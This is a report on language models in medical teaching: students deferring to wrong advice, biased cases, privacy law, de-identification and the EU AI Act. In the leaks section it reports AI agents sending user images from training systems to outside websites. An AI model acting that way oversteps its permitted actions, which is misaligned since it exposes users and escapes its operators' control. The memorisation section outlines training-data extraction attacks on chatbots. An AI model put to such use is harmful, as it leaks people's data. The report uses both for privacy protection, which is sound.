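The rows measure slightly different things, since Khanna and colleagues compared advice with and without reasons, while the other two studies compared AI help with none. Recent models name the correct final diagnosis in more than 90 percent of standard cases, which would exceed all three thresholds. A student who practises such cases with one of these models will probably get more of them right. The model's high average accuracy is less reassuring on topics where it is weak, because the student doesn't know which topics those are.

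### Memory and skill

In these trials, people answered with the advice in front of them or just after reading it. The scores therefore don't show whether a student who picks a planted wrong answer will forget it within days or may carry it into practice. To find out, researchers would have to test the students again weeks later without the model. Leaving medical students with a false belief for a month is hard to justify, but the researchers could use false claims about an invented drug and correct them at the end.

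A few studies measure how students perform without the model after training with it. In the French trial of DocSimulator, students who had practised with AI patients did slightly better in an exam run by teachers, so any errors they met did not outweigh the benefit of practice on that exam. *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records* compared training on expert-reviewed AI-written cases with training on real ones. In a test immediately afterwards, students scored 4.61 points with the AI-written cases and 4.95 with the real ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval ran from 1.0 points worse to 0.3 points better with AI-written cases. The researchers had decided in advance that a loss of half a point would matter, and the trial couldn't rule out a loss that large.

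Loss of skill is a separate worry, because it can happen even if everything the model writes is true. In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) distinguish deskilling, in which experienced doctors lose an ability, from never-skilling, in which students fail to acquire it, and misskilling, in which they acquire a faulty version. They describe a study by Xin and colleagues that followed 372 senior students who used AI diagnostic tools under supervision during 12 months of placements. Students who engaged more with the tools later reported better understanding of AI, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores.

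That is mildly encouraging, but the students rated themselves, and the tools analyzed scans and patient records and weren't chatbots. Surveys of how much students use AI can't show whether they take in its errors either, and *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* warns against reading such surveys as evidence of dependence or impaired reasoning. A better study would test students without AI after a year in which some had used it freely and others hadn't.

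### Warnings, sources and answering first

The simplest remedy is a warning. Kiyak and colleagues showed half of their students a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students switched diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the notice and 15.3 percent without it. So few students followed the advice that a warning had little to reduce, and the confidence interval is compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 32 percent with the notice. The trial gives no reason to rely on warnings, but it doesn't show how a warning would affect students who trust the model more.

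Having the model state its uncertainty may make students more likely to take in its errors. Khanna and colleagues gave some students a single recommendation and others two options with probabilities, such as 70 percent for one drug and 30 percent for another. When the model was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 with the probabilities. They suggest that the explanation made students falsely certain despite the stated doubt.

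Displaying sources works better, but false reliance on the model remains a serious problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a retrieval system for skin diseases that cites passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. In 736 decisions by 46 doctors, accuracy rose from 70.8 percent without the system to 82.6 percent with it. The doctors corrected 110 of their own mistakes but abandoned 23 correct answers.

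The doctors also judged whether each citation supported the system's answer. These judgments were a useful check, since the system was right on 92.9 percent of questions where most raters found support and 65.8 percent of the others. But when the system was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 decisions where the citation seemed to support the system's answer, compared with 23 of 25 where they found no support.

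The numbers are small, and convincing citations weren't assigned at random, so a doctor who was already inclined to switch may have judged the passage more favorably. Even so, students who are told to "check the source" need to check whether it applies to the patient, as well as whether it seems to agree with the model.

There is better evidence for having students answer before they see the model's answer. In the skin study led by Orson Xu, both laypeople and doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. A course assistant could easily prompt students for their own diagnosis before it replies. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the students in Marburg and the doctors in the citation study all answered first, and many still gave up correct answers.

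### Teaching students to find the mistakes

General teaching about AI doesn't reliably protect people from a model's errors. All 44 doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of a model's output, and the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Among the Chinese trainees, those who said they knew more about AI applied looser standards to its answers, while frequent users were stricter. Being stricter doesn't necessarily make a trainee more accurate, because a strict trainee may also reject correct answers.

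Some schools use the model's mistakes as teaching material. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine* describes an exercise that students do in their first month, before any formal teaching on genetic diseases. They criticise ten fixed ChatGPT answers, compare their critiques in small groups and receive individual feedback on the references they cite. Because the answers are fixed, teachers know the errors in advance, whereas they would have more than 150 different outputs to check if students wrote their own prompts.

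The timing is sensible even though the students know little genetics. They can't rely on memory, so they have to search the literature, which is the habit the exercise is meant to build. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* (Colson and Ballard, 2026) proposes a framework for checking a model's output one claim at a time. That should help with explanations that combine true premises with a false conclusion, because a student who judges the passage as a whole may accept the conclusion on the strength of the premises.

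Subject teaching probably matters as much. The Imperial students said pathology and case-based teaching helped them judge GPT-3.5's answers. This is only their impression, but it fits the evidence that people catch errors mainly in subjects they know. To test an exercise, a school could randomly assign students to take it now or next term, then give everyone new model answers on a different topic, some right and some wrong. It should count both the wrong answers students catch and the right ones they reject.

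### Whether biased cases change later judgement

None of these experiments tested whether unrepresentative patients in teaching cases change how students later diagnose real patients. The trials of wrong advice are a poor guide to this question because students can accept or reject the claim in a misleading explanation. When a set of cases is skewed, there is no stated claim for students to check, even if they are given a warning or a citation.

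A randomised trial could test whether students take in a model's bias. Half the students would study 20 heart failure cases with 18 men and two women, roughly the mix that GPT-4 produced, and the other half would study the same clinical stories with ten men and ten women. A month later, all of them would diagnose new patients without a model's help, including men and women with identical symptoms of heart failure. If the first group missed the disease in women more often than the second group did, the skewed cases would be the cause.

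If students recognised heart failure in 80 percent of women after studying the balanced cases and in 70 percent after studying the skewed ones, the trial would need about 290 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That assumes each student is tested on one woman with heart failure, and testing each student on several would reduce the number needed. A third group could study the skewed cases along with a note that about half of real patients are women, which would show whether a single sentence can undo the effect.

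## Patient and student data sent to language models

A teaching case can be accurate and representative and still harm the patient it is based on. Suppose a student on a hospital placement has to present a case at a seminar. He copies a real discharge letter, deletes the patient's name, pastes the rest into his personal ChatGPT account and asks for a case with five questions. He gets a good case within a minute, but he has sent a company outside the hospital a letter about a 52-year-old woman who teaches at a primary school and was admitted on 14 March with a disease that affects 1 in 100,000 people.

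### Where the letter goes

The letter is encrypted on its way to OpenAI's servers, so other people on the hospital's wifi can't read it. OpenAI can still read it, because the model has to process the unencrypted text. According to the help page for its consumer services, OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the US and around the world.

The chat stays in the student's history. If he deletes it, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified it and separated it from his account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. A Temporary Chat would have been safer because it stays out of the history and training, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days.

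People may also read the letter. OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside contractors open chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users and fix faults, handle legal matters and improve its models. Opting out of training prevents only review for model improvement. Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations (Constantin, 2026). Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents and real prompts that some of the chats contain sensitive personal information. Smith (2025) reports that contractors who reviewed chats with Meta's AI saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

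The letter may also become training data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and opting out covers new conversations. A student who opts out after pasting the letter therefore can't count on that to protect it. Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default.

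OpenAI cleans the data first by removing account details and then filtering out names, contact details and account numbers, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. But the student had already deleted the name, and such a filter would probably leave the disease, the age and the job.

### Consumer accounts, contracts and local models

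The same letter would have been better protected in an account the hospital or medical school had arranged, and better still on the hospital's own computers. The table compares the three options, using OpenAI's terms as the example for the two kinds of account.

| | Personal ChatGPT account | Institutional contract | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the letter goes | OpenAI and its service providers | OpenAI, on the terms of the contract | Stays on the hospital's computers |
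| Training on the letter | Possible unless the user opts out | None unless the organisation opts in | Only if the hospital chooses to |
| Who may read it | Authorised OpenAI staff and contractors | Depends on the contract | Hospital staff with access to the system |
| Agreement on patient data | None | Available for some services | Not needed if no outside company handles the data |

The training exclusion in the second row doesn't by itself make an account suitable for patient data, though a lecturer could easily read it that way. It covers OpenAI's Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces and its API, the connection through which other software uses its models. In the US, the hospital also needs a business associate agreement, a contract in which the company accepts legal duties to protect the data. OpenAI offers one to API customers, but it covers only eligible services and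 excludes some features. Some customers' data also stay in encrypted logs, which staff don't review unless the law requires it. Before anyone pastes a letter, somebody has to check that the school has signed the agreement and that it covers the feature they plan to use.

### OpenAI's change of terms in November 2026

Consumer terms can change quickly, even for health data. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations in it. In July, OpenAI let US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ordinary chats. In its announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI extended the promise to any conversation that used the connected data, regardless of the user's training setting.

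OpenAI's promise about conversations lasted less than four months. Under its *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November 2026, the company may use conversations that refer to connected records, and content derived from those conversations, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. The synced records themselves are still excluded from training. This distinction seems to matter little when a chat discusses a test result from the record, since the result may then enter training as part of the conversation.

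The change doesn't affect the pasted letter, which was already under the ordinary consumer terms. But if a school had told students in August that health chats were exempt from training, that advice would have been wrong by December. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that only OpenAI's own promises bind it here, and that it can change its terms at any time. The November update supports her argument, though her comments appear on the blog of Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare organisations and so has a reason to stress the danger.

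### Why deleting the name is not enough

Suppose the patient lives in a county of 200,000 people and has a disease that affects 1 person in 100,000. About two people in the county would have it. If half of all patients are women, and their ages are spread evenly from 40 to 80, then one patient in 16 is a woman in her early fifties. Most counties of this size would have no such patient, and the chance that this county has a second one besides the woman in the letter is only about 12 percent. Her job and admission date nearly rule out anyone else.

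Common details can also single people out when combined. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that 87 percent of Americans had a unique combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Philippe Golle put the figure at 63 percent in 2006.

A reader may not recognise a patient even when the details match only her. A contractor on another continent who reads the letter doesn't know which county it concerns and has no reason to find out, but the students at the seminar know which hospital their classmate works in, and one of them may have a child at the patient's school. For this patient, the finished case may be a bigger risk than the copy on OpenAI's servers. Using a local model doesn't reduce that risk, because the case identifies her wherever the software ran.

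Asking a chatbot to disguise a letter about a patient, with a prompt such as "change anything that could identify her", sends the original letter outside the hospital before any details are changed. The prompt can still improve the finished case.

### Memorisation

In training, a model usually learns general patterns, such as the way discharge letters begin. Sometimes it also learns to reproduce a particular passage word for word, which researchers call memorisation. If a model had memorised the student's letter, someone who typed its opening sentence might get back the patient's diagnosis.

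Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that language models can reproduce text they were trained on. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 came from its training data. Some contained people's names and contact details. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and began to produce training text, and the team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. Both experiments recovered mostly text from the public web.

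In the best-known test on medical text, *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman, Jain and colleagues trained BERT models on hospital notes into which they had inserted invented patient names. They then tried to extract which patient had which condition, but their simple methods could not do so in any meaningful way. The result is weak evidence about current chatbots, because BERT is small and fills in missing words instead of writing long passages. Measurements of how often chatbots reveal clinical notes that users paste into them are hard to find.

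Memorisation is more likely when text is repeated in the training data and when the model is larger. One letter in one chat is therefore a small risk. The risk grows if the letter becomes a standard case and 150 students each paste it into their own accounts for help with the questions, unless the company removes duplicates before training.

### Leaks on record and leaks people fear

Training data can also leak in ways other than memorisation. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had sent data from its training and testing systems to outside websites. The data included 53 images put into ChatGPT by users who had not opted out of training. The agents posted the images to image-hosting sites under unlisted links, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*.

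Hosting companies have since helped OpenAI remove most of the images. Constantin reports that OpenAI would not tell Reuters whether the images showed real people. OpenAI also can't trace them to user accounts, which protects the users' identities but presumably prevents the company from warning them.

Nobody has linked these images to a medical course, but a student who uses an account with default settings to upload a photograph of a patient's rash adds to the same kind of data.

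There appears to be no public record of a confirmed leak of patient details from a medical course through a language model, and the literature on the subject consists mostly of warnings. *The ethical challenges in the integration of artificial intelligence* (Li, Yan and Lai, 2025), a review of 50 papers published up to August 2024, found privacy and data security to be the most prominent ethical concern. Its discussion of privacy covers hacking, weak encryption and data collection without consent, but describes no breach.

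This is only weak evidence that the practice is safe, because a leak would be hard to notice. The patient doesn't know that anyone pasted her letter into a language model, and the student has good reason to keep quiet. If the patient's details turned up somewhere, tracing them to a seminar would be difficult.

### How often students and teachers enter patient details

No one knows how many students or teachers paste patient details into chatbots. The closest figure comes from a survey by Xu and colleagues, in which about a fifth of ChatGPT users had used it to help write clinical notes. Some of them may have asked only for a template, and students outside that group may have pasted in a real record to study from it.

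In interviews in London, Alazzawi and Lam recorded privacy and data concerns in five of 15 students, though the quotation they use to illustrate these concerns is about copyright in research. They warn that students who enter clinical details may pass identifiable information to commercial systems, but they don't report how many had done so. One student liked being able to use ChatGPT "on my phone in clinic". Patients are nearby there, and a hospital's block on chatbot websites may not work on a student's phone.

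Students may also not realise they are doing anything wrong. Only about 4 percent of medical students had received any teaching on the ethics of AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in anesthesiology education* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026). An anonymous survey could fill much of the gap in evidence by asking what people had pasted into language models, what they had removed first and what kind of account they had used. The survey should also include teachers, since they write more cases and have access to more records.

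### What HIPAA requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs medical privacy in the US. It applies to hospitals, insurers, most clinicians, and companies that handle patient data for them. HIPAA counts the supervised training of students as part of a hospital's own operations, so a student on the ward may read a letter about a patient without the patient's written permission. This does not cover sending the letter to an outside company that has no business associate agreement with the hospital. If a student does so, the hospital is responsible because HIPAA treats trainees as part of its workforce.

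HIPAA does not normally bind consumer chatbots. Fortune (2026) notes that consumer health apps fall outside the law and that OpenAI does not describe ChatGPT Health as HIPAA compliant. Patients may choose to give such an app their own records, but the woman in the letter did not make that choice.

HIPAA gives a hospital two ways to de-identify the letter, after which the law no longer covers it. An expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, or the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier. The second method would remove the name, the record number, the day and month of admission, and every place smaller than a state, except the first three digits of some ZIP codes. The diagnosis, the sex and the age of 52 could stay, although an age over 89 would have to be removed. To use this method, the hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information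 could identify the patient.

Removing the county makes the patient harder to identify. In a state of five million people, about 50 would have the disease, and about three of them, besides the patient, would be women in their early fifties. But students at the seminar can work out the county because they know where their classmate is on placement. The rule about actual knowledge matters here, and a careful teacher would also remove the patient's job.

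### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person whom somebody could identify, directly or indirectly, by means they are reasonably likely to use. It has no list of 18 identifiers. If the hospital replaces the name in the letter about the schoolteacher with a code and keeps the key, the letter is still personal data in the hospital's hands. The GDPR would stop applying only if the letter were truly anonymous, and it isn't.

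A hospital needs a legal basis to use any personal data, and for health data it must also meet a further condition, such as the patient's explicit consent. Teaching is not named among these conditions, so the hospital generally has to rely on consent or national law, or make the case anonymous first. A company that processes the data on the hospital's behalf needs a contract to do so, and further rules apply if the data leave Europe. Sending the data through a student's personal account meets none of these requirements.

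Asking patients for permission is easy, and many would agree to help students learn. The request has to describe what will happen to their information, because permission to discuss a patient's illness in a seminar doesn't cover sending the patient's letter to a chatbot company.

If a student admits to sending patient data to a language model, the hospital has 72 hours under the GDPR to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put the patient at risk. Under HIPAA, it has up to 60 days to notify the patient, unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. Schools therefore need students to report mistakes, and harsh punishment would discourage them from doing so.

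### Student essays, recordings and grades

Teachers hold sensitive data about students too. Suppose a lecturer pastes 40 reflective essays into a personal chatbot account and asks for draft grades. Each essay has the student's name at the top, and one describes the writer's depression.

In the US, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) protects student essays. It covers records that relate directly to a student and are maintained by the school or someone acting for it, including grades and exam recordings. The school generally needs the student's written consent to disclose these records. It can share them without consent with a contractor that performs a service for the school, but only if the school directly controls how the contractor uses and keeps them. The school doesn't have that control when a lecturer sends records to a language model through a personal account.

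Removing students' names may not be enough to comply with FERPA, which also protects details that would let a reasonable person in the school community identify the student. In a class of 80, an essay about taking a year off for depression could identify its author. The law restricts schools, not students, so a student may paste her own essay into any chatbot. Enforcement is weak. The government can withhold federal funding from a school that breaks the rules, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that students can't sue under FERPA.

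The EU's top court ruled in 2017 that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. The GDPR therefore applies when an EU school uses a language model to grade the answers.

Recordings are harder to anonymize than essays because a voice can identify the speaker, and a recorded interview includes a second person, who may be a real patient. A school could transcribe the recording on its own computers and send the model only the text, with names removed. It would still have to keep the recording for a while, because a student who appeals may need it to show that the software transcribed her words incorrectly. The school could reasonably delete it once the deadline for appeals has passed.

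### De-identification tools

Software can find and remove identifiers in a letter before anyone sends it. *Bridging the gap between AI and traditional teaching methods in medical education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends de-identification and local data storage but does not test either. Research on hospital records gives some idea of how many identifiers the tools miss.

In *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (2008), Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues estimated that their program found 94 percent of the identifiers in a test set of nursing notes. It missed no patient names. Fourteen clinicians working by hand each found between 63 and 94 percent. A later neural-network system by Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues (2017) found 97.4 percent in a standard set of records, and current tools may well be better.

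A discharge letter contains many identifiers, so even a miss rate of 2.6 percent can leave some in the text. If there are 20 and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one remains is 41 percent. If a careful clinician then reads the letter and catches 94 percent of the remaining identifiers, the chance falls to about 3 percent. The real figure would be higher, because the clinician may also miss an unusual nickname that the software missed. Some misses also matter much less than others; an overlooked date, for example, is less serious than an overlooked surname.

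These rates cover only the kinds of identifier the researchers looked for. A tool could find all 20 in the student's letter and still leave in the description of a schoolteacher with a very rare disease. Somebody who knows the area has to judge from the whole description whether a local reader could recognise her.

Changing a patient's details to hide their identity can also make the case medically inaccurate. In the Marburg trial, ChatGPT wrongly gave juvenile arthritis as the answer for a 20-year-old with rheumatoid arthritis. If a teacher disguised her by changing her age to 15, that answer would become plausible. Changing her job or home town would be safer, provided neither is relevant to the disease.

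### Invented patients, contracts and local models

For most teaching, the simplest way to protect patient privacy is to use an invented case. The lecturer gives the model a learning objective and a few textbook features of the disease, and the model generates the rest. Because the case contains no real patient's data, a consumer account is good enough. The drawbacks are those of any model-written case, including factual errors and an unrepresentative mix of patients. An invented case may also lack the incidental details of a real one, such as an abnormal test result that turns out not to matter.

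When a course needs real notes, an institutional contract is probably the most practical choice. Contracts cost money, and most schools in the AAMC's 2024 survey gave students no secure access to an AI tool. Students without access will use their own accounts. Some risk remains even with a contract. Conrad Stosz, a researcher at Transluce, told Mills that an agent working for a business user could plausibly take an action that reveals sensitive information. This is a concern rather than a documented case, but a school can reduce the risk by not connecting agents to patient records when it only needs a teaching case.

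A local model keeps the letter in the building. The hospital then has to buy suitable computers, keep the software up to date and control who can see the logs, which will contain copies of everything that staff paste in. It may also have to accept a weaker model. In the grading study by Feng and colleagues, the model that a hospital can run itself matched the experts less often than the main model did. The loss may matter less for writing cases, which is a different task from grading and produces a draft that a teacher will edit. A school could test this by having both models write cases from invented letters and asking teachers to compare them without knowing which model wrote which.

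## Rules and guidance for medical schools

In the US, privacy law limits what a medical school may send to a language model, but guidance on bias and accuracy is mostly voluntary. The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for software that grades students or selects applicants, but they don't apply until December 2027.

### The AAMC principles

The main US guidance is the AAMC's *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Under its seven principles, schools should keep human judgment central, use AI ethically and openly, give learners equal access, train teachers, involve other disciplines in teaching about AI, protect privacy, and evaluate tools in the settings where people use them. An earlier list on AAMC slides had no separate principle on privacy. ChatGPT produced the first draft of the principles in September 2024, and the AAMC completed version 2.0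 in July 2025.

AAMC's *Ensure Ethical and Transparent Use* advises schools to look for algorithmic bias through regular data audits and to review whether their remedies work. It doesn't specify what to count or how large a gap is acceptable. A school could check every case for offensive language and believe it had done the audit, even if 90 percent of the heart failure patients in its case bank were men.

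None of the AAMC's principles specifically covers accuracy. The AAMC relies instead on human judgment and on evaluating each tool in its intended setting. Evaluating tools this way makes sense because a model that writes good biochemistry cases may write poor anatomy questions. Human judgment is a weaker safeguard, since even trainees who are told to judge a model's answers accept most of the wrong ones.

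The AAMC advises schools to specify which kinds of information people may share with AI systems, and to adopt policies that comply with privacy laws such as FERPA and the GDPR and include explicit consent. It also wants schools to document each tool, its purpose, how it handles data and its "underlying algorithmic processes". Schools can't document much about those processes for a commercial chatbot, because the company doesn't publish them. Recording the model version and the prompt would be more useful, since a colleague could then repeat the request and check the output.

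The AAMC's principles, which it calls "foundational yet flexible", are not binding, and it sets out no inspections or penalties. In *Navigating the Future* (2025), Northeast Ohio Medical University describes them to its staff and students as flexible guidelines rather than rigid rules.

The AAMC has a separate list of principles for selecting students and residents, one of which is protection against algorithmic bias. Another, *Protect Data Privacy*, asks schools to collect only the data they need for selection and to publish a policy that covers how they store and delete it. The same advice would also suit lecturers who use a model to grade essays.

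### The AAMC competencies

The principles mostly cover how schools use AI. The AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* is a national framework of the skills learners should have to use AI safely, effectively and responsibly, from medical school onwards. Like the principles, it is guidance, and the AAMC does not penalize schools that ignore it.

The share of US and Canadian medical schools with AI in the curriculum rose from 53 percent in 2023 to 77 percent in 2024, according to the AAMC. These figures don't show how much the schools taught about AI or whether the teaching worked. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the doctors misled by planted errors had all taken an AI course.

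### Accreditors and examining bodies

Accreditors have more power than the AAMC because a school depends on their approval. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which accredits MD programmes in the US, requires a fair and timely system of summative assessment, the kind that produces grades. The General Medical Council requires UK medical schools to set fair, reliable and valid assessments. These rules cover the use of AI in assessment even if they don't mention it. An assessment that marked down students with a particular accent would be unfair whether a person or a model did the marking.

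But general rules like these don't help a school discover that it has a problem. More specific requirements on language models are hard to find from either body, or from the World Federation for Medical Education, which sets global standards and evaluates accrediting agencies instead of inspecting schools itself. NBME states that experts write its exam content, but this doesn't bind schools that write their own exams.

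### One school's policy applied to a case

George Washington University's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the MD Program* hold staff and students who use AI tools accountable for accuracy, judgment and ethical conduct. Users must disclose their use of AI, evaluate its output for bias and inaccuracy, and comply with HIPAA, FERPA and the university's data rules. Work that students submit must reflect their own understanding.

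Under this policy, a lecturer who hands out a model-written heart failure case with the wrong ejection fraction is responsible for the error. This is a good rule for factual errors because one careful reader with the right knowledge can find them.

Making each user responsible for the output they use works less well for bias, because 20 lecturers can each follow the policy and approve a reasonable case about a man, and nobody is responsible for the whole set of cases. A school therefore also needs to name someone, probably the course director, to count the male and female patients across the set once a year.

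Some policies leave less to individual judgment. *School of Medicine Policy on Student Use of Generative AI in UME*, posted by AACOM, the association of US osteopathic medical colleges, forbids students to enter patient data into unauthorised public AI tools under any circumstances. Students may use AI to write patient notes only if the tool is part of the hospital's own record system. These rules have the advantage that students can follow them without understanding de-identification. But a ban on public tools is easier to obey when the school offers a protected one, and most schools did not in 2024.

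### How the EU AI Act classes educational software

The AI Act classifies software by the use its maker intends. "High-risk" systems are legal but subject to strict requirements. Four uses in education are high-risk: deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes, deciding what level of education a person can enter, and detecting cheating in tests.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interprets these categories. Its main distinction is between summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, and formative evaluation, which gives students feedback to help them improve. Only summative evaluation makes a system high-risk. The table applies the Commission's examples to a medical school.

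| Use | Likely class | Closest example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring OSCE interviews for a grade | High-risk | Grading of tests and exams |
| Practice reports that teachers later use in grading | High-risk | Learning assistant whose reports inform grades |
| Feedback on practice interviews only | Not high-risk | Tutoring and feedback systems |
| A student's own use of a chatbot for revision | Not high-risk | Voluntary informal learning |
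| Evaluating applications | High-risk | Automated admissions system |
| Answering applicants' questions about entry requirements | Not high-risk | Admissions chatbot |
| Checking a finished exam for unclear wording | Exempt | Exam quality checker |

The second and third rows could describe the same software. An AI patient that gives students practice scores is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if the school intends teachers to use those scores in final grades.

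The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that adding a human examiner doesn't change a model's risk class. A model used as a second examiner, as in the study by Feng and colleagues, would still be high-risk because its scores help determine grades.

Some grading software may already be illegal under the Act, which bans systems that infer students' emotions from biometric data such as the voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The virtual reality system that scored nursing students' empathy from their words and voice would come close to violating this ban. Judging whether a student said something kind is different from inferring what she felt, so a European school should ask the vendor which of the two its software does.

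### Whether writing exam questions is high-risk

A model that only drafts questions for a graded exam is a harder case because the Commission gives no example of one. The simplest argument for leaving it out is that nobody is evaluated until a student answers a question and somebody marks the answer.

Two examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* suggest different answers about whether a model that writes exam questions would be exempt. The Commission exempts a tool that generates questions to help a teacher find out whether a student is ready for a course, because the tool only prepares for the teacher's judgment. It also exempts the exam quality checker in the table, but partly because the checker doesn't change the exam's content or difficulty. A model that writes the questions affects both. In the Swiss exam, for example, GPT-4o's items were easier than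 the experts' items even after three rounds of selection.

Question writing will probably fall outside the high-risk class, especially where teachers choose and edit the items. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which was open for consultation until 23 July 2026, doesn't settle the matter, and even the final version won't bind the courts. A school that buys such a tool can ask the vendor to explain its classification in writing. A company that claims an exemption has to document why it applies.

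The exemptions don't apply to a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance. Writing the same 100 questions for everyone isn't profiling, but writing each student a personal exam based on their past mistakes probably is, so a tool that does this couldn't use an exemption if its purpose fell within one of the four listed uses.

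### Duties and dates

Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, usually the company that makes the system. It must manage risks, examine the training data for possible bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a number, and the provider states the system's accuracy in the instructions.

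A school that uses the system has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell students that it helps decide their grades. Public institutions must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. *EU Legislation*, a guide from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), states that systems for admission, grading and exam monitoring will mostly be high-risk.

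A school can also become a provider without meaning to. If it sets up a general chatbot that was not sold for grading to grade exams, the Act may treat the school as the provider of a high-risk system, which has heavier duties. Lecturers who use ChatGPT to grade essays are unlikely to have considered this.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Systems built on language models may not stay exempt for long, because vendors often replace the underlying model, but it isn't clear that every replacement counts as a significant design change.

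One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the law. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

The same regulation weakened a duty that applies to both ordinary and high-risk uses of AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

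Another change should help schools audit models for bias. To check whether a model grades ethnic minority students unfairly, a school needs to know which students belong to a minority, and European law restricts the use of such data. Under European Union law, organisations that use AI may now process sensitive data, with safeguards, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, this permission covered only the providers of high-risk systems.

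### How strict the rules should be

The case for auditing a system before use is strongest for grading, because students can't choose another grader and their complaints are unlikely to reveal a small bias against a group.

The e-Assessment Association's *Not all AI in assessment is high risk* accepts strong safeguards where AI materially affects results or progression, but objects to applying them equally to tools that support examiners, such as those that draft questions. It argues that exams already go through moderation, statistical checks and appeals, whether or not anyone used AI. The distinction is sensible, although the association's members include technology companies, which would gain from lighter rules.

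Its argument about existing checks applies better to a national examining body than to a medical school. Small classes don't give reliable item statistics, and reviewers can miss weak distractors, as they did in the endodontics study. A wrong answer key also harms every student who knew the right answer, so the lower legal risk of question writing doesn't mean errors affect fewer students.

EU lawmakers have partly accepted the complaint about burden, and the European Union cites higher-than-expected compliance costs as a reason for changing the Act. US schools face pressure to move faster. AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026) reports that two educators and an AI expert urged school leaders at the AAMC's annual meeting in November 2026 to quickly change what they teach and how.

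Strict rules may also lead teachers to hide their use of language models. A lecturer who needs committee approval to draft a case with one can use a personal account at home, where the school can't see the prompt or provide a privacy contract. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in medical schools, but it is plausible because many students and teachers already use these tools and few have a protected system. The AAMC recognises part of the problem when it asks schools to create a safe environment for teachers to explore AI.

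This objection is weak for audits that take little work. A course director can ask a model for 20 heart failure cases and count the men. If the model chose men and women equally often, only about one set in 5,000 would include 18 or more men, so a skew as large as GPT-4's would be obvious within an hour. Smaller skews take more work to find. The school would need about 200 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a model that makes 60 percent of patients men when half should be, though a program can generate and count them.

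A grading audit is slower because it needs real students' answers and trustworthy human scores. Schools can reasonably require one before a model's marks count, and let teachers draft cases in a protected system without asking permission. Schools need to repeat both kinds of check when they change models, since a new model can have different biases.

### Whether policies change behaviour

Evidence that written policies change how people use language models in medical schools is hard to find. The AAMC's figure of 77 percent is the share of schools that teach about AI, not the share that have rules on its use, and a school can have rules that few people have read. AACOM advises teachers to learn the reasons behind their institution's data rules as well as the rules themselves. This seems wise, because a student who thinks privacy only requires deleting the name from a letter may paste the rest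 into a language model, believing it is safe.

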